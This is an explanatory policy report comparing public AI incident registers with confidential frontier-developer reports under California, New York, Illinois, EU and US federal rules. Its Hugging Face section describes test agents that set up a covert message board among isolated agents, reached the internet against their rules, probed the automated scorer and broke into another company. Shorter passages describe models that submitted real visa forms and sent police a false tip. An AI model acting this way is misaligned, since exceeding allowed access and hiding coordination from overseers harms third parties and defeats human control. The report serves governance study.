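# Public incident registers and confidential frontier AI safety reports

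## What an AI incident report contains and who can read it

An AI incident report describes something that went wrong with an AI system, including what the system did, whom it harmed, why it happened and how its operators responded. Some reports are in databases that anyone can search. Others go to a government office that may not release them, and many probably never leave the company. California, New York and Illinois now require frontier developers, meaning companies that train AI models using computing power above a legal threshold, to report a narrow class of severe events called critical safety incidents. Several such laws keep the individual reports from the public. Supporters of reporting disagree sharply over who should be able to read the reports.

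### Incidents, near misses and registers

Here, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or crossed a limit its operator had set. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Neither definition is settled. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the definitions in use and found that they differ on whether to count events that caused no harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, counts a "near harm event" as well as actual harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the EU's AI Act count only harm that occurred. California's category mostly requires death, injury or catastrophe, but includes some cases where a model deceives its developer and nobody gets hurt. An AI agent that escapes its test environment and then does nothing is therefore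 an incident under the definition above, arguably a near harm event for the database, and not a "serious incident" under the EU Act.

A public register is a database of individual incidents that anyone can search. Examples include the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and a repository called AIAAIC. These registers draw on news coverage and submissions from the public, so an event inside a company usually reaches them only after someone discloses it. AIAAIC defines an incident as an event that "becomes public".

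A confidential report goes to an official body or a trusted intermediary, and the public cannot obtain it. In the United States, public-records laws let anyone ask a government agency for a document it holds, but an exemption usually keeps these reports closed by allowing or requiring the agency to refuse. Because the exemption applies to the agency, the company can normally still publish its own account, and nearly everything the public knows about the case below came from the company.

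### Three documents that people confuse

"Safety report" is a loose phrase, and people use it for documents that have little in common.

An incident report describes one past event. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes reporting as a one-way notice that a company must send to an authority within a fixed period after a qualifying event. The Forum distinguishes this from information sharing, in which developers, researchers and governments continuously exchange knowledge about weaknesses and threats, and from incident response, the work of containing the damage. The Forum runs an information-sharing channel but takes no part in mandatory reporting. It also warns against designing sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties.

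Companies run their strongest models internally, often well before release, and a model can do damage there too. California asks the largest frontier developers to assess the catastrophic risk this internal use could cause and send officials a summary, even if no incident has occurred. In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a similar document, the Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied internal models and non-public information. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Risk assessments can include incidents in this way, which is one reason people confuse them with incident reports.

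A safety framework is a company's published statement of how it tests its models and what it will do if they prove dangerous. A model report, often called a system card, describes one model around the time of its release. Sidhu and colleagues read the frameworks of eleven developers and found that about half indicated a dedicated process for responding to incidents and investigating them. OpenAI's cited a response plan but gave no operational detail. None of the eleven frameworks would show whether anything had gone wrong recently. A company can therefore publish hundreds of pages of safety documents while every incident report it has filed remains confidential.

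### The fields of a report and their readers

AI incident reports have no standard form. The European Commission has published templates, the OECD has a list of 29 criteria, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has proposed components for a mandatory scheme. In broad terms, all three bodies ask when the incident happened, which system was involved, what harm occurred and why, though in different depth. The Commission asks little about causes at the start because it expects a company to send a first report early and identify the root cause in a final one. The OECD and CSET want detailed categories from the outset. Sidhu and colleagues favour letting reporters mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown, which seems sensible given how little a company may understand in the first week.

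| Field | What it records | Who would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Date | When the event began, when it ended, when someone noticed | Affected people checking whether it touched them; regulators and litigants asking how long the company knew |
| System | Model, version and setting of use | Other developers and customers with the same system; researchers looking for patterns |
| What happened | The sequence of events | Nearly everyone, attackers included |
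| Harm | Type, severity, people or property affected | Affected people, litigants, regulators |
| Cause | Faults in data, model or surrounding software; misuse; human error | Researchers and other developers; litigants trying to show negligence |
| Safeguards that failed | Which controls did not work, and why | Other developers with similar controls; regulators; attackers |
| Repair | What the company changed, and by when | Regulators and affected people; attackers, if the repair is incomplete |

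An attacker would mainly use an incident report's details of the method and the broken safeguard, while a plaintiff's lawyer would mainly use details such as the date on which a manager first heard of the problem. Security and fear of liability are therefore reasons to withhold different fields, and an argument for withholding one field does not automatically apply to the rest.

### The Hugging Face breach

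In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks by operating computers, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had not directed them at any real company.

The problem began during training, two months earlier. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, dates the first relevant note to 12 May, when an agent used an internal software server to request a missing file from other agents. Others found the note and left their own, creating an improvised message board among agents that OpenAI had intended to keep apart. By 26 May, some had also reached the internet against the rules of their environment. Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI saw both the board and the disallowed internet access. But OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a companion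 post to the report, that the leaders who handled the next stage were unaware of the board and of what it meant.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and to the message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) featured that decision prominently. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the server. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control, and rebuilt the server. On 6 July it told the software's maker, JFrog, about the flaw. JFrog appears to have been the first outsider to learn anything, though it learned only about the software bug.

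Testing resumed on 7 July. Within about a day the agents had a new message board and internet access again. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. They ran code on 41 of its servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous agent system but lists the underlying model as unknown. The company had reported the matter to law enforcement, promised to contact any affected parties directly, and advised users to replace their access tokens. A day later, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls what followed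 "a stunning turn of events". A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to a cache of Hugging Face credentials. When they contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, it had already replaced two of those credentials and found an OpenAI server name in its own investigation. The information for the "system" field therefore came from a private exchange between the two companies.

OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. It named the models involved and described its findings as preliminary, but did not mention the May sightings or the June alert. On 28 July it added that agents had used exposed credentials on four accounts at four other services. On 5 August two OpenAI employees described the message board in a forty-minute talk at Black Hat, a security conference. According to Küsters's summary of the talk for the think tank CEP, *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, the agents'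 activity was discovered only through the outage, roughly two months after the activity began. On 26 August OpenAI reported that staff had first seen signs of it earlier, in late May. The public therefore learned that staff had seen warning signs five weeks after OpenAI's first disclosure, and only because OpenAI chose to publish this.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI also agreed terms on 29 July for an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Their findings appeared on the same day as OpenAI's own report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits for the analysis.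 The agreement covered seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions METR had previously proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed.

The investigators had extensive access to records of the agents' behaviour. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and estimated that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI stresses that the agents were searching for answers to the test, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. These explanations overlap but differ in emphasis, which is why a second opinion is useful for the "cause" field of an incident report.

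The agreement gave no access to information about OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the May activity and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The parties also excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the security damage, the quality of OpenAI's investigation and repairs, and whether the episode was part of a wider pattern. The 27 June alert fell within the permitted dates, but how it was handled was the kind of matter the agreement excluded. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when.

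OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the broad terms of the engagement. It limited verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from over a hundred in METR's private report. METR states that, apart from the places it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also admits that its investigators knew a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting and redaction. The investigators stand by their conclusions, and there is no particular reason to doubt them, but any inquiry that depends on an invitation is under this pressure from the start.

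### What officials received

California did not require a report. According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" of the state's law. The law's exemption for confidential reports made no difference here because no report had been filed under it. The state's attorney general has announced an investigation, and members of Congress have demanded records from OpenAI with little success.

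OpenAI did notify the authorities in Europe, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI governance research group. Whether it had to is disputed. Küsters argued that the breach probably fell outside the AI Act because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Küsters's argument fits the internal research model better than the whole event, since METR found that about 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. The EU's AI Office is now investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' hacks, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026).

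The public learned about the attack from the victim's blog, then from OpenAI's blog, a conference talk and two voluntary reports. These accounts gave far more technical detail than a register entry normally holds, which counts in favour of voluntary disclosure. But the disclosures began with a victim that had noticed the attack and was willing to say so. Mission Local notes that Reuters later linked OpenAI to an undisclosed hijacking of a German website by autonomous agents in May.

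Advocates of a public register want each incident published under the company's name, so that affected people, researchers and the press can judge the company's conduct without waiting for it to volunteer information. Defenders of confidential reports want only officials to see the details, because they expect companies to admit more and attackers to learn less that way. Supporters of a mixture would keep individual reports confidential but require someone to publish the lessons that other developers and the public can use.

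## What current laws publish and what they withhold

California, New York and Illinois all make reports of the most serious incidents confidential, and an office in each state produces an anonymized summary once a year. New York and Illinois copied much of California's wording but changed the deadlines, the recipients and some of what companies must publish. The European Union (EU) instead weighs secrecy against a general right of access to documents. The US federal government has issued voluntary guidance and is designing a reporting channel.

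### What California requires companies to report

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The bill has no start date of its own, so it took effect on the state's default date, 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

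Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident, which is any of the following:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model using deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

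A risk counts as a "catastrophic risk" only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage, which does not include a fall in a company's share price. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

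These definitions help explain why California did not require a report on the Hugging Face breach. The breach was a cyberattack, but nobody was hurt, and it is hard to argue that the known losses reached $1 billion. Only the deception category arguably fits, and it would require both that OpenAI was deceived and that catastrophic risk demonstrably increased.

The reporting rules are in section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) must provide a reporting mechanism with four fields:

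- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- "a short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

The statute does not require the company to say what caused the incident, which safeguards failed or how the problem was fixed, so a half-page report might satisfy the law. The list of required contents is a minimum, and OES could ask for more.

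A company must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. This can be an authority other than OES, such as the police. A company that learns more after filing may amend its report but is not required to. A separate clause forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

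Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue over a missing report, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must also report incidents but face no fine under the law if they don't. The law encourages but does not require reports of incidents involving models below the computing threshold.

The public can also report critical safety incidents. OES must review the companies' reports and may review the public's. The law also protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they take serious concerns to the attorney general or federal authorities.

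### Who may read a California report

SB 53 exempts three kinds of document from the California Public Records Act: critical safety incident reports submitted to OES, reports on the catastrophic risk of using models internally, and reports from protected employees. The exemption covers each kind of document as a whole, so OES does not have to show that releasing a particular report would cause harm, or release the harmless parts. The exemption does not expire. Companies face a stricter rule for the safety frameworks they publish. They may redact only for listed reasons and must generally describe and justify each redaction.

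California's constitution requires lawmakers to justify a new limit on public access to official records. In the bill's last section, the California Legislature said that the exempted documents may contain information that could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". It did not mention trade secrets there, or argue that companies would be more candid in private, the usual defence of confidential reporting. Part of the stated reason also weakens with time, since publication can hardly compromise a response that is already over.

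Exemptions in California's records law generally let an agency refuse a request for a record but don't forbid the agency to publish it. SB 53 requires OES to limit reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know, but it has no matching requirement for incident reports. OES could therefore arguably publish an incident report, though there is little sign that it does. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, which links to the reporting portal, says that developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially.

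The exemption may also leave out 24-hour warnings to police departments, because read literally it covers only reports submitted to OES. The police would then have to rely on other exemptions, such as those for investigative files, to withhold such a warning.

The attorney general or OES may send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. SB 53 has no separate rule for these copies. A state agency could probably still refuse a public records request for its copy, because the exemption applies to the report itself, but a federal agency would apply federal law.

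The exemption protects companies from records requests but little else. SB 53 contains no safe harbor, which would spare a company punishment or reduce it if the company reported honestly and on time. The law also doesn't stop the attorney general from using a report as evidence or a court from ordering its disclosure in a lawsuit. A company's lawyers will review the "short and plain statement" with these risks in mind.

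### California's yearly summary

From 1 January 2027, OES must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. OES must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and anything that another law bars it from releasing. It decides for itself what meets these criteria, and SB 53 does not require it to indicate where it has left something out. The lack of such a requirement is odd, since companies have to flag their redactions.

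The yearly summary that SB 53 requires OES to send to the Legislature and the Governor is a public document. SB 53 does not mention publishing the summary, but it requires OES to transmit it "pursuant to Section 9795". Under the California Legislature's *Government Code section 9795*, a state agency that submits such a report must also post it on its own website, and the report must include a web address where people can download it.

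The first summary may contain very little. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, and OES need not review reports from the public, so some of those reports may never be included. The Hugging Face breach will probably not appear. The word "beginning" leaves some doubt about whether the first summary is due on January 1, 2027 or at some point during that year.

The attorney general must produce a similar yearly summary of the employees' reports, on the same timetable and under the same posting rule. The summary must also protect the employees' confidentiality.

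### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated rewrite on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, published by the law firm Wiley. The rewritten act takes effect on 1 January 2027, replacing the original start of 90 days after enactment. IRMI, which publishes guidance on risk and insurance, also gives 1 January, but *From Transparency to Oversight*, published by the law firm Kilpatrick, gives 1 July 2027.

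RAISE uses California's definition of a critical safety incident and the same four fields. But the New York Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026) gives a company 72 hours to report, starting when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to have a "reasonable belief" that one has. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes these terms as a concession that lawmakers won from the governor, whose proposal had followed California in allowing 15 days and requiring a report only once an incident had definitely happened. The change of trigger may matter more than the shorter deadline, because a company that is still investigating cannot wait until it is certain.

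In New York, reports go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office may send them to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. The state's public-records law exempts the reports, and the legislature explicitly extended the exemption to copies held by other government bodies. California left open whether its exemption covers such copies. A state legislature cannot, however, exempt a copy from the federal government's records law.

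The exemption for summaries of internal-use risk contains a small drafting error. It refers to assessments submitted under section 1421, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. A requester could therefore argue that the exemption does not cover them, though a court would probably treat the wrong section number as a drafting mistake.

The office's first yearly summary is due from 1 January 2028. It will leave out the same kinds of information as California's and recommend changes to the law. The office must send it to the governor and eight legislative leaders and committee members, but section 1422 does not require the office to post it and has no cross-reference like California's. RAISE does not list the summary among its exempt records, so the public could presumably request it.

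New York's office also has a power that California's lacks. Under the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), the office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including for "post-critical safety incident information". It could therefore try to make companies publish something about each incident without a new statute. It is unclear how far such a rule could go while the reports themselves stay exempt, and a company might well sue.

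The New York Legislature's *Section 1428* (2026) requires the office to publish the names of large frontier developers that have filed the disclosure statements they need to operate in the state. Readers of an anonymized summary will therefore know which large companies it could be about. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

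### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or Public Act 104-0538, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. Each report goes to the state's emergency management agency and to the attorney general, who can sue companies for the same maximum penalties as in New York.

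Illinois exempts five classes of record from its Freedom of Information Act:

- reports of critical safety incidents
- reports assessing catastrophic risk from internal use
- unredacted versions of independent audit reports that officials hold
- auditors' working papers and notes that officials hold
- reports from protected employees

The third and fourth classes exist because Illinois, unlike the other two states, requires outside audits. From 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has followed its own safety framework and the act's other rules on such frameworks. The company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

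From these audits, the public could learn that a company had ignored its own incident procedures, a fact that neither California nor New York would require anyone to publish. A company's framework has to describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the auditor must describe any material deviations from the rules. The public will not learn about each incident from the audits, and companies choose the redactions, within limits set by the act.

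As written, the act may let a private auditor see more of the company's records than the officials who enforce it. The auditor gets the unredacted documents, but the act entitles the emergency agency and the attorney general only to the audit report "with redactions". It then exempts any unredacted copies they hold, perhaps because lawmakers expected officials to obtain such copies during an investigation.

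Illinois's emergency agency must produce its first anonymized summary by 1 January 2029 and send it to the General Assembly and the Governor. An incident in January 2027 could therefore go unmentioned, even anonymously, for almost two years. The act does not require the agency to post the summary. Like New York, Illinois will publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements.

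### If federal reporting replaces state reporting

All three laws let a company follow federal reporting standards instead of the state's if the state has designated a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter standards. The federal document does not have to require any report to the state.

In California, a company that reports under a federal system could stop sending incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, and its incidents might no longer appear in the state's yearly summary. New York prevents this by requiring the company to send the state a copy whenever it reports to federal authorities. Illinois has no such rule, but it will accept a federal system only if that system also requires equivalent independent audits. If Congress passes a reporting law, these clauses could determine whether the state summaries include any incidents.

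### The EU's secrecy rules

The AI Act has two main reporting duties. The first, in Article 55, covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Signatories to the Commission's code of practice accept deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

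Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities. Reports are usually due within 15 days, or sooner after a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice its reports should start on the same dates. The amendment did not postpone Article 55, which has applied since August 2025.

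For both duties, Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. In particular, they must protect trade secrets, investigations, public and national security, and legal proceedings. The article does not make any class of document confidential as a whole, and authorities can still exchange information and issue warnings.

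Reports that follow the Commission's template should eventually include a root cause, so the AI Office may hold a much fuller account of an incident than California's four fields would provide.

Anyone living in the EU can ask for that account under Regulation 1049/2001, the general law on access to documents held by EU institutions. The Commission must refuse if release would undermine public security. It must also refuse if release would undermine commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. If only part of a document is protected, the Commission must release the rest. Requesters can challenge a full or partial refusal in court.

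When someone requests documents under Regulation 1049/2001, EU courts have allowed the Commission to presume, without examining each document, that whole categories of file are confidential, such as those in merger and state-aid investigations. It appears unsettled whether that presumption extends to AI incident files, and the Commission has an obvious incentive to argue that it does. The regulation does not cover national authorities, so access to the Article 73 reports they hold will depend on each country's own law.

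The EU therefore lets the public argue for the release of an individual report, which the American states largely rule out. But the AI Act does not provide for a yearly summary of incidents, so people who never request a report may learn nothing about what happened.

### The federal practices and the White House channel

Two federal efforts took shape in October 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) traces the first to an episode at Anthropic. One of the company's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

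The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. Days later it assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The task force's demand is not a statute, and the reporting process had not yet been designed when the assignment was announced.

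The next day, the technical standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, published the second effort, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Its ten practices are for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) calls the document the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing test environments, but notes that it is voluntary.

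The agencies use the administration's term "super intelligence" for advanced AI. They define a control incident as an incident in which AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise either the limits an operator set on the task or measures meant to ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

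This covers far more than the state laws. A control incident need not injure anyone or even affect anyone outside the company. The visa applications appear to qualify, and so does the Hugging Face breach, since OpenAI had not told its agents to attack a real company. Neither appears to meet the states' definition. But if someone uses hidden instructions to trick a model into misbehaving, the agencies do not treat the instructed actions as the primary cause of a control incident. The task force's channel is broader and, according to Hoefer, includes jailbreaks, in which users get around a model's safeguards.

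The last three of the ten practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly. Hoefer reports that the guidance also creates channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies. Federal officials thus recommend that companies share some information publicly after incidents, which no state law requires, but companies can decline to do so. The arrangements are also unfinished, since NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin sent in November, lists the sharing of incident information as an area for future work.

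### Which freedom-of-information exemptions could apply

Voluntary guidance cannot create an exemption from the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), so an agency can withhold a requested AI incident report only if an existing exemption covers it.

The Freedom of Information Act exemption most likely to apply is Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A developer's unpublished account of a failed safeguard would probably qualify, but details the developer has already published would not.

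Exemption 1 protects properly classified information, which could matter for a model with dangerous hacking abilities. Exemption 7 protects some law enforcement records, but an agency that collects incident reports only to learn from them might struggle to use it. Exemption 5 can protect officials' internal deliberations about a report, but it fits poorly with a report that a company wrote.

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, and its effect depends on which agency holds the report. The NSA has a broad statute that protects information about its activities. CISA can protect information that companies voluntarily submit about the security of critical infrastructure, if the companies request protection and the information meets the legal tests. NIST has no comparably broad protection. A company worried about disclosure therefore has reason to consider which agency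 it sends a report to first.

FOIA also requires agencies to release any part of a document that they can reasonably separate from the exempt material. If a federal agency holds an incident report, the report could thus be easier to obtain, at least in part, than one on the same event held by California's government. FOIA does not cover White House bodies that only advise the president, so a requester could not use it to obtain a report held only by such a body. It would cover a report held by Michael's department.

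### The rules compared

| Law or channel | Who files | Deadline | Who reads the report | What the public gets, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force since 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers; the public may | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk to life | OES, and other officials if it or the attorney general passes the report on | Anonymized yearly summary beginning 1 January 2027, posted online |
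| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers; the public may | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | Office in the Department of Financial Services, and other government bodies at its discretion | Anonymized yearly summary beginning 1 January 2028, with no posting duty in the act |
| Illinois, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers; the public may | 72 hours from reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | Emergency management agency and attorney general, and other officials if they pass it on | Redacted yearly audits from 2028; anonymized summary by 1 January 2029, with no posting duty in the act |
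| EU, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | No scheduled summary; access requests case by case |
| EU, Article 73, in practice from December 2027 | Providers of high-risk systems | Usually 15 days, less for the gravest incidents | National market surveillance authority, which notifies the Commission | No scheduled summary; access depends on who holds the report |
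| US federal practices and task force | Developers, voluntarily under the practices | "Immediately", according to the task force | NIST, NSA and CISA; officials running the task force's channel | Whatever companies share or a FOIA request obtains |

All the fixed deadlines start when the company discovers the incident or has reason to believe it happened, which can be much later than the incident itself. In another episode that Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October, and the police complained of a delay of about two months. The tip would not have been a critical safety incident, but even if it had been, New York's 72-hour deadline would have started running only in September. None of the three state laws would have required Anthropic to tell the Philadelphia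 police unless there had been an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

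## The case for a public register that names companies

The Philadelphia police eventually learned that an AI model had sent them a false tip, but many people harmed by AI systems never learn that AI was involved. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), a list of new cases by the lead editor of the AI Incident Database, includes an allegation that hiring software from Eightfold AI secretly scored job applicants for employers. A rejected applicant would have seen only the rejection. Two other cases involve facial recognition, and either could look like a local mistake on its own. Police in Maryland allegedly relied on it when they arrested the wrong person in 2021, and police in Florida reportedly arrested a commercial crabber in 2024 after a false match.

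The argument for public registers starts with people in this position. Someone who finds both arrests in one database can contact the other person, or take two cases to a lawyer instead of one. If the entries also name the supplier, they can check whether both police forces used the same software. Sean McGregor, the database's founder, argued in the paper that introduced it, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), that being able to link to an entry helps people convince others that something needs fixing. A yearly total doesn't help with this because it doesn't identify individual cases.

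### Patterns, repairs and officials

Outsiders who can read individual reports may also find patterns that companies and agencies have missed. The usual precedent is medicine. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, describes FAERS, the US Food and Drug Administration's public database of bad reactions to drugs. Outside researchers search it for links between drugs and reactions that the agency has not noticed. In the RADAR project, which began in 1998, academics working with regulators investigated individual cases. They found adverse reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that clinical trials and routine monitoring had missed, and their work led to official warnings and new drug labels.

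Those researchers could have done little with a report that left out the drug's name, and the same presumably goes for an AI model. But Gailmard and colleagues ask only for open access to "anonymized" incident data, and they don't say whose identity an agency should remove. An agency could remove patients' names with almost no harm to research, but open access would lose much of its purpose if the product's name were removed too.

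Advocates also expect that naming companies will give them a reason to fix problems. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, McGregor argues that without good official statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm that the least responsible one caused. A careful company would then benefit from a record that distinguishes it from careless ones. Another supporter of disclosure quoted in the article expects the pressure to spread along the supply chain, since a supplier has more reason to prevent failures if it knows its customers must disclose them.

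Self-driving cars offer some support for naming companies. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that Uber suspended all its self-driving operations after a fatal crash in 2018, and that several states investigated. They attribute the quick response to the industry's structure, in which a few companies run identifiable fleets under government permits. Because regulators also had power over the cars, it is hard to say what naming Uber publicly would have achieved on its own.

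Evidence from the AI Incident Database is less encouraging. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) sorted all 962 incidents in the database in March 2025 by developer, deployer (whoever put the system to use) and victim, then closely read the 48 that editors had tagged as having a public response. Only 5.8% of incidents added since the database began its drive to collect responses had received one. Large technology companies that had both built and run the system often gave no formal response. The strongest demands for new laws followed deepfakes, whose makers were usually unknown. Organisations that were victims also seemed to get more substantial responses than individual users did, though the evidence was tentative.

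If naming companies reliably shamed them into responding, Richards and colleagues should have found more responses. However, a company can repair a fault without announcing it, and editors may have missed some announcements.

The last part of the argument is that a public register lets people outside government check whether officials act on incidents. California legislators were able to ask in August why the state had received no report on the Hugging Face breach, because the companies had already described it publicly. If a company had instead filed a confidential report and the state had done nothing about it, nobody outside government would have known there was anything to act on.

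### How the AI Incident Database works

McGregor started the AI Incident Database in 2018 as a spreadsheet, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, now runs it. The database lists only two incident editors, Atherton and McGregor, who describe their process in the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026).

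Anyone can submit a report through a web form. In the database, a "report" is a source document, usually a news article, and the submitter supplies its address, title, author, date and full text. An editor then checks that the source describes a specific event, that the event caused or nearly caused harm, and that the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system.

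Editors count a robot's dangerous behavior as near harm if it continues until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, because then a built-in safeguard worked. Many near misses inside AI companies would not count under this rule.

Next, the editor looks for an existing entry on the same event. All reports about one event, including later lawsuits and statements by regulators, go under one incident number, so a heavily covered case doesn't inflate the count. One incident has 58 reports. If a separate event involves the same system and similar causes and harms, editors can record it as a variant of the earlier one. Finding these matches by hand is slow, and *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that would suggest which existing incident each new report likely belongs to.

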